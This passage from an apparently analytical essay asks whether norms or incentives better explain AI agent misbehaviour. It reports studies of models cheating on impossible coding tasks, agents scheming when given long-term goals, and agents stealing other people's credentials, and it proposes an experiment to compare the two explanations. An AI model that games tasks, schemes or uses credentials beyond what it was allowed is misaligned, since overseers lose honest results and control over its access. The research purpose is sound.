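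A stronger reply is that norms depend on what training rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that developers had trained to have a certain character and that rarely cheated on impossible coding tasks. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, a model trained on assigned rules cheated on 52% of one set of problems, compared with 13% for a model whose rules were grounded in values. After ordinary coding practice, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, respectively. Good norms held up fairly well under ordinary training, and the value-grounded ones held up much better when training rewarded cheating, but neither kind prevented it entirely.

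A model can also recognise a norm without acting on it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of parts of the July incident. The agents rarely expressed ethical reservations during the task, but when asked afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that this was wrong. The goal can matter a great deal too. In *SchemeArena* (2026), giving agents an explicit long-term goal raised the scheming rate to between 74% and 81%, although the four models tested are now old.

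Norms seem clearly better than incentives at explaining why two models behave differently in the same test. They are less reliable for forecasting, because a change in training, an impossible task or a successful teammate can weaken them. An experiment that varied both norms and incentives at once would make the two explanations easier to compare. Researchers could give agents the same network with and without a direct route to the goal, and with and without a rule against using other people's credentials. If norms matter more, the rule should prevent most credential thefts even when there is no direct route. If incentives matter more, opening the direct route should prevent most of them even without the rule.
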